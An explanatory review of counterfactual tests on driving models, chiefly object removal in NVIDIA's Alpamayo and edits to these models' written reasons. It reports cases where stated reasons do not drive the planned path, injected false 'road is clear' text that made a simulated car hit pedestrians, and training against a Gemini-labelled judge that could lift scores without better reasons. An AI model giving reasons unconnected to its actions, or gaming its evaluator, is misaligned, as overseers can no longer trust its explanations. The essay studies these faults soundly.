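To test whether a car would have driven on without a pedestrian, researchers edit her out of the camera image, run the model again and compare the two planned paths. They fill the gap with plausible background (inpainting) instead of a black patch. A heat map can show a bright patch over the pedestrian, but it can't show whether the car would have driven on without her. Researchers can also repeat the test for every object in the scene and rank the objects by how much removing each one changes the plan.

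### The object that turns "stop" into "go"

In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) removed objects from video to find what they call the risk object, the thing that made a human driver stop or swerve. Their network takes in about a second of video and predicts whether the driver will go or stop. When it predicts a stop, the software hides one vehicle or pedestrian at a time, in every frame, and runs the network again. It then picks as the risk object the one whose removal raises the "go" score the most.

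The test used everyday drives recorded by Honda's research institute, in which people had marked the object the driver reacted to. The software scored 81.0% when the driver had stopped for congestion but only 27.0% when the driver had stopped for a crossing pedestrian. Picking an object at random would have scored 5.5% and 7.1%, respectively. A choice counted as correct only if the software's box overlapped the annotators' box closely enough, so in some of the failures the software may have picked the right object but drawn its box inaccurately.

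The annotators marked the cue they thought was correct, whereas removing objects shows what affected the network's prediction. A mismatch can therefore mean that the method worked and the network was relying on something else. But the method always selects a risk object, because it picks the one with the highest score even if no removal changes the prediction to "go". If the network had predicted a stop because of a red light, the method would still identify a car or a pedestrian as the cause.

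In one scene, the software gave high risk scores to every pedestrian in a group, although the driver would have stopped even with one of them missing. Li and colleagues suspected that their way of hiding a person inside the network also weakened the signal from the people beside her. When they instead painted each person out of the image and ran the same network, the scores fell, so the way a person is removed can evidently change the result.

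*Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2023) groups this work with Waymo's removal of objects from ChauffeurNet's inputs. A follow-up by the Honda group, *DROID* (2021), redesigned the network that predicts the driver's response. The networks in all of these studies were small by today's standards and did not give written reasons for their actions.

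### The three parts of Alpamayo 1

Panda and colleagues applied object removal to a much larger model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which the company first released as Alpamayo-R1. It has three parts:

- The vision encoder divides each camera image into patches and turns them into 180 tokens, each a long list of numbers describing one area of the picture.
- The language model processes these tokens together with the car's recent motion and any text prompt, then writes the reason for its decision.
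- The action expert turns random noise into a path in ten steps. The path consists of 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds.

The model has a vision-language backbone with 8.2 billion parameters and an action expert with 2.3 billion, according to its documentation, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025). It normally receives four frames, a tenth of a second apart, from each of four cameras. These 16 images account for 2,880 of the 3,006 input tokens that Panda and colleagues count.

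According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the action expert reads the language model's cache rather than a single summary of the scene. The cache stores intermediate results for every token of the images, the motion history and the written reason. Information about a pedestrian can therefore reach the path through the results stored for the image tokens that cover her.

NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes the Alpamayo models as cloud-based teachers that developers use to train smaller models to run in cars. It also lists a newer, larger version, Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights NVIDIA released in August 2026. The results for Alpamayo 1 therefore describe an openly available research model, and a smaller model trained from it could rely on different cues.

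### How to measure the effect of one object

Panda and colleagues took 210 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recordings made in Boston and Singapore. From each scene they chose the front-camera frame in which an object detector found the most objects. A second program traced the outline of each object, and Google's Gemini image editor then replaced one object with background in each edited image. This gave 3,062 edited images, about 15 per scene.

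Because Alpamayo's paths vary with the random noise it starts from, Panda and colleagues sampled several for each image and averaged them point by point. Let p̄ₜ be the average position at time step *t*, and *T* the number of steps. They measured the effect of an edit in two ways:

Average deviation: AD = (1/T) × Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original)‖

Final deviation: FD = ‖p̄_T(edited) − p̄_T(original)‖

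The average deviation is the mean distance between the two averaged paths, and the final deviation is the distance between their end points. If the three points of a path shift by 0, 1 and 3 metres, the average deviation is (0 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 1.33 metres and the final deviation is 3 metres.

Neither number has a direction. A shift of 3 metres could mean that the car stops sooner, stops later or moves sideways, so a researcher studying braking would also need the change in planned speed.

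Averaging can also mislead when the model is undecided. Suppose that 9 out of 10 sampled paths stop at a crossing and one continues for another 30 metres. After an edit, two of the 10 continue. The model has become twice as likely to drive through the crossing, but the averaged end point moves by only 3 metres.

### Which objects changed the path

The table shows how often each of the five most influential types of object had the largest average deviation in its scene.

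| Object | Number in all scenes | Scenes in which it ranked first | Share of these objects that ranked first | Mean AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,566 | 78 (37.1%) | 5.0% | 0.348 m |
| Person | 604 | 48 (22.9%) | 7.9% | 0.458 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 41 (19.5%) | 7.7% | 0.482 m |
| Truck | 183 | 30 (14.3%) | 16.4% | 0.505 m |
| Bus | 47 | 9 (4.3%) | 19.1% | 0.663 m |

Cars rank first most often because there are so many of them. They make up 51% of the objects but rank first in only 37.1% of the scenes. An object chosen at random had a 6.9% chance of ranking first (210 of 3,062). An individual car was less likely than that to rank first, people and traffic lights were only slightly more likely, and trucks and buses were clearly more likely.

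Size probably explains much of this. The top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for those ranked second. A vehicle that fills much of the image is often close to the car, so it should matter more. But removing a larger object also leaves a larger hole for the image editor to fill. If the object is a bus, the editor has to generate a whole section of street. Panda and colleagues argue that realistic inpainting lets them attribute the change in path to the missing object rather than to the editing. They could have tested this by having the editor refill an equally large area of empty road, much as Zhang and colleagues replaced random cells to test a heat map.

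Removing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.758 metres on average, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one. A red light should have the larger effect, because it is a reason to stop. But the study could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights, and the red and green lights were in different scenes. Panda and colleagues suggest that a car waiting at a red light has a more predictable path, so any edit there causes a larger shift. If so, part of the difference comes from the situation rather than the light. Changing a light from red to green in the same image would be a better test.

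Most of these effects are also small. A steady change in acceleration of *a* moves the end of a 6.4-second path by ½ × *a* × 6.4² metres. The mean final deviation was 1.318 metres for people and 2.241 metres for red lights, which correspond to changes of about 0.06 and 0.11 metres per second squared. An ordinary firm stop takes about 2, so the average removal had far too little effect to turn a stop into normal driving. Many of the people were presumably on the pavement, where they should have little effect. A few removals had much larger effects, and the highest average deviation for a person was 5.276 metres.

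### A pedestrian who had already crossed

Some of the rankings would puzzle a driver. In one scene, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path. In others, a ball-shaped roadside fixture outranked a person crossing the road, and a traffic light whose signal was not visible from the camera outranked the car directly ahead. In one scene, the most influential object was something the detector had labelled a tennis racket. The 17 fire hydrants had a mean deviation of 0.540 metres, higher than the mean for people or traffic lights.

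Taken at face value, these cases are what an investigator is looking for, because a competent driver would not name the cue that changed the path. Panda and colleagues say that such cases seem to be typical, though they give no count.

They also report that removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases. They read this as a sign that the model isn't simply tracking the objects that matter most for safety. But one would expect a similar figure if most removals had only a random effect on accuracy, because a small random change to the path would bring it closer about half the time. There was plenty of room for such a change to help, since even with all cameras working, the best of six Alpamayo paths was on average 1.22 metres from the human's in NVIDIA's own test on difficult scenes.

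### How far the rankings can be trusted

Panda and colleagues ran the whole experiment three times with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random noise. If the model responded strongly to one object in a scene, that object should rank near the top each time. Only 39.7% of the top-three objects stayed in the top three, and 14.6% kept their exact rank. Across all objects, 5.7% kept their exact rank.

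However, the rankings were not purely random. If each run ordered the 15 objects at random, an object in the top three in the first run would have only a 4% chance of being in the top three in both of the others. An object's best and worst ranks differed by 4.7 places on average, compared with about 7.5 for random orderings. The rankings therefore reflected something real about the objects, but they varied too much between runs to support a claim about a single object in one scene, including the pedestrian who had already crossed.

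Panda and colleagues conclude from the unstable rankings that the model rarely relies on a single object. That may be true, but averaging too few paths would also make the rankings unstable. They don't report how many paths they averaged, or how much the average varies between seeds on the same image. Without the second figure, we can't tell whether removing the object caused a shift of 0.4 metres.

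The study also reports, as evidence of disproportionate influence, that the top object's deviation was more than two standard deviations above the scene's average in 70.5% of the scenes. But the highest of 15 numbers is nearly always well above their average. Even if the numbers are drawn at random from an exponential distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large, the highest is on average more than two standard deviations above the mean.

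Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, removed objects from the input to PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects instead of camera images. This let them delete an object without leaving a smear. The order of the list should not affect the plan, but in practice it does slightly. To measure this noise, they first shuffled the list many times and recorded how much the plan changed. In 99% of cases the planned speed changed by less than 2.0 metres a second and the path by less than 1.5 metres. They then counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the speed or the path by more than these limits.

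With a limit that high, an object that makes the car slow down by 1.5 metres a second counts as irrelevant. Some noise would still exceed the limit. With 15 objects in a scene and a 1% chance of a false result for each, about one scene in seven would contain at least one object wrongly classed as relevant. The 1.5-metre figure applies to PlanT, but Alpamayo needs its own limit, because the mean average deviations in Panda and colleagues' study, which measure the same kind of shift, are all well below 1.5 metres. Researchers could set one by running each unedited image with many pairs of seeds and recording the differences.

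Another way to judge the size of a shift is to compare it with the shift from blanking all the cameras. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) makes this comparison for objects that a model names in its stated reason.

### One still image from one camera

Panda and colleagues blanked every camera except the front one and gave Alpamayo a single still image instead of a short video. This made the experiment practical, because otherwise they would have had to remove each object consistently from up to 16 images. But NVIDIA says it trained the model mainly on four cameras with four frames each, and tested it only with that input. The nuScenes recordings also come from different cars and cameras.

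Using a single image instead of video matters most for the pedestrians. Video shows whether a person is moving away from the lane after crossing or stepping out into it. In a still image, the model has only posture and position to go by, and either person could be about to walk in front of the car. The odd ranking may therefore come from the missing video and be weak evidence of how Alpamayo treats pedestrians when it has its normal input.

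The blank cameras could also have affected the results. Three of the four views were missing, so at least three-quarters of the image tokens contained no picture. The model still received the car's recent motion and may have relied on it more than usual, which would make all the objects in the image seem less important. Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, accepts varying numbers of cameras and would be better suited to this kind of test.

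### When two things would each stop the car

Removing one object at a time fails predictably when a car has two good reasons to brake. For example, a car might brake at 4 metres per second squared for a pedestrian alone, for a red light alone, and for both together. If either is removed, the car still brakes at 4 because of the other. Both therefore get a score of zero, which wrongly implies that the car had no reason to brake.

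Drivers often have more than one reason to stop. Li, Chan and Chen give the example of a driver who stops behind another car at a red light and would have stopped for the light anyway. Panda and colleagues mention a scene with a person on the crosswalk and two red lights, and they accept that such combinations limit what they can learn by removing single objects. They took their images from the busiest frame of each scene, where overlapping reasons to stop are most likely, so some objects may have scored low even though the model could stop for them.

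The same problem arises when researchers remove a whole type of input. In the Baidu experiments with a simulated car, Li and colleagues deleted the list of obstacles, found no significant change in the driving score, and concluded that the list was insignificant for planning. But the model also had cameras and lidar, which could detect the same obstacles, so the result shows only that the model could drive about as well without the list.

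Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, start with an empty road and add one vehicle at a time, instead of removing vehicles from the full scene. In their example, a car waits to turn left at a T-junction while two others approach. Removing either one doesn't change the car's behaviour, because it still has to wait for the other. Adding either one to the empty road makes the car wait, so both count as relevant.

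In one case from their study, the measurement disagreed with human judgement. They tested Autoware's planner with a vehicle that was going to stop at a junction and give way, and adding this vehicle didn't change the planned path. In an earlier collection of scenes, human annotators had marked the same kind of vehicle as important. Lusvarghi and colleagues regard their measurement as more accurate, and it does describe more accurately what affected Autoware's plan. But the annotators were judging what a driver should take into account, and a careful driver might well slow down in case the other car fails to stop. Autoware also had perfect information about where the other vehicle would go, which no driver has.

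Adding objects one at a time has the opposite weakness, because it misses braking that only a combination of objects causes. Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a slow lorry and has to brake because another car is in the next lane. If only the lorry were there, the self-driving car would overtake without braking, and if only the other car were there, it wouldn't brake either.

Shapley values are a compromise. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. A researcher adds the objects to an empty scene in every possible order, records how much braking each one adds, and averages each object's contribution across the orders. In this case, whichever of the pedestrian and the light is added first contributes 4, and the other contributes 0. Each therefore has a Shapley value of (4 + 0) / 2 = 2, and the two values add up to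 the car's actual braking.

The table compares the three methods, with braking in metres per second squared.

| | Pedestrian and red light | Slow lorry and car in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Braking with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Braking with only one | 4 | 0 |
| Braking with both | 4 | 4 |
| Effect of removing one from the full scene | 0 | 4 |
| Effect of adding one to the empty scene | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 2 | 2 |

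Shapley values avoid the misleading zeros, but they are the same in both columns. An investigator therefore can't use them to determine whether the car would brake for the pedestrian alone or only for the pedestrian and the light together, a difference that could determine whether it stops for her at a green light. The results of the separate runs are more useful for this than any single score.

Another obstacle is the number of images needed. A scene with 15 objects has 32,768 combinations, each requiring its own edited image. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations, and Atakishiyev and colleagues list them among the methods already used to explain driving decisions. A less demanding check is to remove objects in pairs, which adds 105 images for the same scene, or in groups that give the same reason to stop, such as all the red lights at a junction.

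Even when every combination has been tested, there may be no fact about which of two sufficient causes stopped the car, so people choose one by convention. When NVIDIA's annotators wrote the reasons that Alpamayo learned from, they were instructed to prefer the immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead, to a background condition, such as a red light farther up the queue. This rule is sensible for short explanations, but it isn't based on how much either cause affected the car's path.

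### Following a removal through the network

Object removal looks only at the model's inputs and outputs. Panda and colleagues also compared Alpamayo's internal computations for the original and edited images. At each layer, they took the list of numbers the network computed for a given token in each run and calculated 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. The result is 0 if both lists have the same proportions, and it grows as the proportions diverge.

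In the vision encoder, the difference at the position of the removed object was about −0.0000001. Panda and colleagues take the negative sign to mean that the filled-in background is more consistent with itself than the original object was. But the difference is calculated as 1 minus a cosine, which can't be negative. A value this small is a typical rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, so the measured difference was effectively zero. That is very odd, because the edit had replaced those pixels and later layers responded to it. The measurement may have used the wrong tokens, perhaps those of a blank camera. Whatever the cause, the result is poor support for the study's conclusion that the encoder doesn't distinguish between types of object.

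The language model showed little difference in its first 15 layers. The difference then grew to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks by the last layers, but stayed near zero for cars and bicycles. When the editor removed a bus, the tokens for the rest of the picture changed even more than those at the bus's position. Panda and colleagues suggest that the model reinterprets the rest of the scene once a large vehicle is gone. The editor may also have altered more of the picture in those cases.

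They then looked at the last token before the action expert takes over, which they call the trajectory hand-off. They sorted the removals into four groups, based on whether the difference at this token was above or below its median and whether the change in the path's accuracy was above or below its median.

| | Larger change in accuracy | Smaller change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger trace at the hand-over | 33.0% | 16.9% |
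| Smaller trace at the hand-over | 16.9% | 33.1% |

In 16.9% of the removals, there was almost no effect at the hand-over, but the outcome still changed. In one of these, the average deviation was 1.18 metres. Panda and colleagues call these removals silent and conclude that the influence of the removed objects bypasses the hand-over token.

NVIDIA's description of the model suggests a simple explanation for cases where the path changed but the last token before the hand-over to the action expert did not. The action expert reads the stored results for every token, so a change in the tokens that covered the pedestrian can affect the path without showing up in the last token. A monitor that checked only the last token would miss it. But some of these cases may just be noise in the sampled paths, which would change the outcome without changing anything inside the language model.

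The percentages are a poor measure of how common the problem is. A median splits any set of results in half, so the two mismatched groups will always be about equal in size. If the trace and the outcome were unrelated, each of the four groups would hold about 25% of the results. The actual figures show only a loose relationship.

Panda and colleagues also describe the action expert as a powerful amplifier, because the changes it produced were on average 115 to 180 times as large as the differences at the hand-over, and more than 1,000 times as large in some silent cases. These ratios are large partly because they involve dividing by numbers close to zero. If the expert also gets information from other tokens, the difference at the hand-over is the wrong denominator.

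### What the tools could not explain

Panda and colleagues tested whether the network represented a removed bus as a bus. They used the logit lens, a tool that decodes a language model's intermediate numbers into words as if they were its final output. Removing an object changed the probability of its name by only about 0.00001, and the word "bus" even became slightly more likely after the bus was removed. They infer that the model has no word-like concept of an object at any layer. They also conclude, more safely, that a tool made for text doesn't work well on image tokens.

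They acknowledge a larger limitation, which is that their tools measure what differs between two runs but can't show which internal calculation caused the path to change, or trace the route that the silent removals took. As with driving logs, a number inside the network that changes along with the path may have no influence on it.

Activation patching, which intervenes inside the network, could give better evidence. A researcher runs the original image but replaces some of the network's internal numbers with those from the edited run. If replacing only the tokens at the pedestrian's position makes the car stop braking, information about her reached the path through those tokens. The researcher can test the hand-over token the same way. Panda and colleagues name activation patching as a suitable method, but their results come from comparing runs.

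The researcher also needs to know what the numbers stand for. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains that single units in a network usually respond to several unrelated things, because the network has learned more features than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these features. It rewrites each list of numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time, and it is trained to keep enough information to reconstruct the original. Ideally, each entry then corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a pedestrian near the kerb.

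*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) checks such features with edited images. For each scene, a vision-language model proposes at most one change from a fixed list, and an image editor makes it. The possible changes include adding or removing a pedestrian, adding a stop sign and turning a green light red. The last of these allows the direct comparison of red and green lights that Panda and colleagues' study lacked.

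A feature that becomes active when a pedestrian appears doesn't necessarily make the car brake. The network might use it only to write about the pedestrian. To show that the feature matters for braking, a researcher would have to switch it off while the pedestrian is still in the image and check whether the planned speed rises by more than it varies between two runs with different seeds.

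## Driving models that state a reason for braking

A vision-language-action model may write a sentence such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before it plans a path. Accepting this sentence as the reason the car braked assumes that the written reason helped to produce the braking and that the pedestrian caused the model to write it. These two assumptions need separate tests.

A pedestrian can cause a driving model to state a reason for braking without that reason causing the braking. For example, a model might detect a pedestrian and write that it is braking for one, but plan its path only from the car's own falling speed. The stated reason can also cause the braking when no pedestrian prompted it. A model might write the same sentence at every painted crosswalk, including empty ones, and brake because of it.

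### From describing the scene to stating a cause

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, by Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, outlines how driving models came to use language. DriveGPT4 and DriveLM, both published in 2024, produced scene descriptions and answers to questions. DriveVLM, from the same year, analysed the scene in stages and named a manoeuvre. By 2025, AutoVLA generated a chain of reasoning before its path, and Alpamayo-R1 generated a single sentence linking the decision to its cause.

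The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes this history as a shift from talking about driving to producing paths. It warns that some models derive both the text and the path from the same visual features, so the path need not depend on the text. Writing out long reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving, so developers look for faster versions. These may keep the improvement in driving that came from training on written reasons but lose the link between reason and action.

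NVIDIA tried to improve the reasons given in the texts used to train these models. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier training texts for describing things that did not directly affect what the car did. Some also cited events that happened after the driving decision, because the labelling process had exposed the whole video. Each of NVIDIA's own texts is tied to one explicit driving decision and includes only the factors behind it. This should make the texts better explanations of why the recorded driver braked, but not necessarily of why the model brakes.

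*ORION* (2025), which describes another model of the same name, makes a stronger claim. It presents example drives in which the model identifies the correct cause and then plans a path "following the reasoning instruction", and treats them as a sign of interpretability. The examples show only that the model's text and path agree.

### Editing the reason and keeping the images

Manalu and colleagues tested the first claim on AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They let each model write its reason for a recorded scene, edited the text and fed it back. The model then planned a new path from the edited text and the same images, motion history and random seed. They made five kinds of edit:

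- deleting the text
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
- swapping in a decision from another scene
- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example turning "nudge left" into "nudge right"
- negating the decision with a fixed template, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the path is clear

A path can shift because the wording has changed even if the meaning hasn't. To allow for this, the researchers also fed in a harmless paraphrase and subtracted its effect. For each scene they calculated

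Δ = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after the paraphrase, original path)

where D is the average distance between two paths, point by point. They then compared Δ with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

In an invented example, negating the stated reason moves the path by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.3 metres, so the difference, Δ, is 0.6 metres. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 3 metres, then changing the reason's meaning has 20% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

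Subtracting distances can understate a small effect. If new wording shifts a point 0.3 metres forward and new meaning shifts it 0.4 metres sideways, the point ends up 0.5 metres away. Subtracting the 0.3 metres for wording leaves 0.2 metres for meaning instead of 0.4.

The table gives each average Δ as a share of the same model's blank-camera shift. The DriveLM set has 799 scenes, and PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of recordings, has 349.

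| Model and recordings | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Shift with blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 3.24 m |
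| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 3.28 m |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of ordinary text mattered more than its meaning. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. This is consistent with ORION's design, in which the planner receives a compressed summary from the language model instead of the words themselves. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had larger effects, possibly in part because the input was unfamiliar, like the black patches that disrupted image classifiers.

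Alpamayo 1.5 is the only one of the four models that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. But deleting its reason moved the path hardly any further than paraphrasing it did. The most likely explanation is that the model's own reason usually repeats information the planner already gets from the images, so deleting it changes little, while a false reason adds something new and shifts the path.

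*VLADriveBench* treats the two Alpamayo models as a comparison of training methods, because 1.5 went through reinforcement learning and the tested version of R1 did not. But the paper notes that 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the difference between them.

The averages also don't show how much the path changed in individual scenes. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path, on average, 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did. An ordinary firm stop from 50 km/h shortens a 6.4-second path by about 41 metres, so a mean of about 2 metres could come from a slight change in every scene or from a complete reversal in one scene out of 20, which would be far more dangerous for pedestrians.

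### Removing the object that the reason names

To test the second claim, Manalu and colleagues edited the images, not the text. They took the object that a model had named in its reason, removed it from every frame, and let the model write a new reason and plan a new path. They removed 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, but did not run ORION on edited images. They discarded scenes that still showed traces of the object, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights.

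None of the new reasons mentioned the removed object. This is good evidence that the models originally mentioned those objects because they were visible. A model that mentioned a pedestrian at every crosswalk, occupied or not, would have failed this test.

But the test covers only objects that were there. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 reasons from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand and judged 50 of them unreliable. In 43 of those, the reason relied on something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle directly ahead that was actually in the next lane. They chose the scenes for variety, and one person labelled most of them, so a third is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary driving.

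The object-removal test provides weaker evidence about the path. Manalu and colleagues describe the results in words but don't say how far the paths moved, and they don't report removing unrelated objects as a control. We therefore can't tell from their data whether removing the named object affected the path more than removing another object would have.

After an object was removed from a scene, a model's new reason and new path could disagree. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the object removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

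### Agreement and influence are different things

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons matched the accompanying paths. They took scenes where the model had written that it would go left or right, and recorded which side the path ended on.

| Model and recordings | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
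| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

AutoVLA's text predicts the direction of the model's path very well, but changing the text's meaning has little effect on that path. The driving instructions in the model's input may explain this, since an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left.

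The Alpamayo models do no better than chance, but the test probably underrates them. Many of their statements describe small nudges within a lane. A car can nudge left around a parked van and end up back in the middle of the lane, or nudge left on a road that curves right and end up well to the right of where it started. Yu and colleagues point out that a path's raw coordinates can mislead unless they are compared with the lane. In their own check, which took the scene into account, Alpamayo 1.5's path matched 74 of its 100 reliable reasons.

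*VLADriveBench*, from Uber's self-driving group, likewise found that how often a model's text agreed with its driving was a poor guide to how much the text influenced the driving. The researchers tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the CARLA driving simulator. Of the three, ORION's text agreed with its driving most often. To test whether the text affected the driving, they took a passage ORION had written while braking and fed it back to the model throughout an ordinary drive. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by an average of 0.437 metres.

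They then shuffled the words into nonsense, and the planned distance fell by almost the same amount, 0.429 metres. Replacing the whole passage with the repeated word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. The text therefore affects ORION's path, but not through the meaning of the words, so someone reading the passage could not predict its effect on the car.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text it was given. When the researchers fed in a sentence about a pedestrian while the road was empty, the car travelled 14.9 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. They also put a real obstacle in the road while feeding in text that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car had stopped for every obstacle without this false text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four.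 The false text made no difference when the obstacle was a stopped car in the lane, apparently because the stopped car was conspicuous enough.

Alpamayo's own mistakes had similar effects. On an empty suburban road, it wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced that text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time. An investigator reading the original text would have learned fairly accurately why the car was braking, even though the speed bumps and animals did not exist.

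These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real recordings, and CARLA's computer graphics may weaken its vision enough to give the text more influence. *VLADriveBench* therefore calls its measurements upper bounds and invites the developers to repeat them on images familiar to the model. Manalu and colleagues used the same kind of recordings as NVIDIA and still found that the text had some effect, whereas *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that conflicting reasons for the same scene led to nearly identical paths.

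### What a fully faithful chain would look like

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a faithful reason and describes an attempt to train a model to meet that definition. The Stanford-led team, which includes a researcher at NVIDIA, first compared two versions of Alpamayo, from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator read both versions' reasons for 200 samples and judged whether the two reasons differed and whether each fitted the scene. The team separately measured which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

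Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the stated reason stayed the same or got worse. Steering improved most reliably when the reason also improved, so the two were at least partly related. Foutter and colleagues reasonably call the link inconclusive. The comparison relied on human judgements of the text, without editing it to see whether the path changed, so it couldn't show whether the path depended on the reason.

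Their definition treats a decision as a chain of five items:

1. the observation *o*, which includes the camera images
2. a description of the scene, z₁
3. a justification for the manoeuvre, z₂
4. a decision in standard terms, z₃, such as "yield" and "lane keeping"
5. the path *a*

In a fully faithful model, each item depends only on the one before it. The probability of producing a particular text and path from an observation is then

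p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

where p(x | y) is the probability of x given y. Nothing in the last factor refers to the camera images, so they can affect the path only through the text. If a researcher overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the model has to plan a right turn.

No practical driving model could follow this definition exactly. The decision "yield" doesn't include the distance to the pedestrian, so a planner that received only that word couldn't determine where to stop. Foutter and colleagues' own planner also receives the images when it produces the path. The definition is more useful as an ideal for choosing which links to test.

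### Why a consistent reason can still be false

Testing those links properly would require interventions throughout training, which Foutter and colleagues consider impractical, so they check for consistency instead. A judge compares five pairs of items, such as the image and the scene description, or the decision and the path, and the reason passes only if every pair is consistent.

They present consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful chain. A model that brakes only because its own speed is falling, but writes about a pedestrian who happens to be crossing, could pass all five checks.

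The argument that consistency is necessary works only if every step in the chain is also sensible. Alpamayo's imaginary animals are a counterexample. The text about them helped to keep the car stopped, so in that respect it was a faithful account of the braking, but a consistency check would mark it down because the animals were not in the image. That true account of a mistake would be more useful to an investigator than a convincing story about a pedestrian who had no effect on the braking.

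### Using a critic as a training reward

Foutter and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, Pinocchio, as the judge. They assembled 40,000 examples, some with deliberate contradictions, and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label each pair as consistent or inconsistent. Four people checked 100 of the examples, and Gemini agreed with their majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's labels on new examples with a balanced accuracy of 87%, a measure that weights consistent and inconsistent examples equally.

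During reinforcement learning, a driving model earned more reward for staying close to the human driver's path and for giving reasons that Pinocchio rated as consistent. Pinocchio estimated the probability that each of five pairs was consistent, and the reward for consistency was the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. If all five were 90%, the sum was −0.53. If one fell to 10%, the sum dropped to −2.72, so one low probability reduced the reward sharply even when the other four were high.

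The researchers compared this model with several others that had the same starting point but different rewards. In the two main comparisons, one model was rewarded only for path accuracy, and the other was rewarded according to a score from an off-the-shelf vision-language model that compared the driving model's reasoning with a reference answer. The table gives the share of outputs that Gemini judged consistent on about 20,000 German driving scenes.

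| Pair of items | Path accuracy only | Off-the-shelf judge | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Image and justification | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and decision | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Decision and path | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

The definition calls for comparing the justification with the scene description, but Gemini's instructions were to use the image and ignore the description. The scores therefore don't measure whether the justification is consistent with the description.

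### How the gains were scored

Foutter and colleagues report that Pinocchio reached 61.4% faithfulness, compared with 57.5% for the off-the-shelf judge and 43.4% after training for path accuracy alone. They give the improvements as 4% and 18%, which are differences in percentage points. The relative increases are about 7% and 41%.

Gemini supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio and also scored the final outputs. The driving model was therefore in effect trained to score well with Gemini, which gave it an advantage over a model trained with a different judge. Any mistake that Gemini makes regularly could raise the score without improving the reasons. The 4-point lead, which was only 2.4 points on American recordings, is small enough for this to matter. The 18-point lead is harder to explain this way, but ratings by people who had no part in the training would be a better test.

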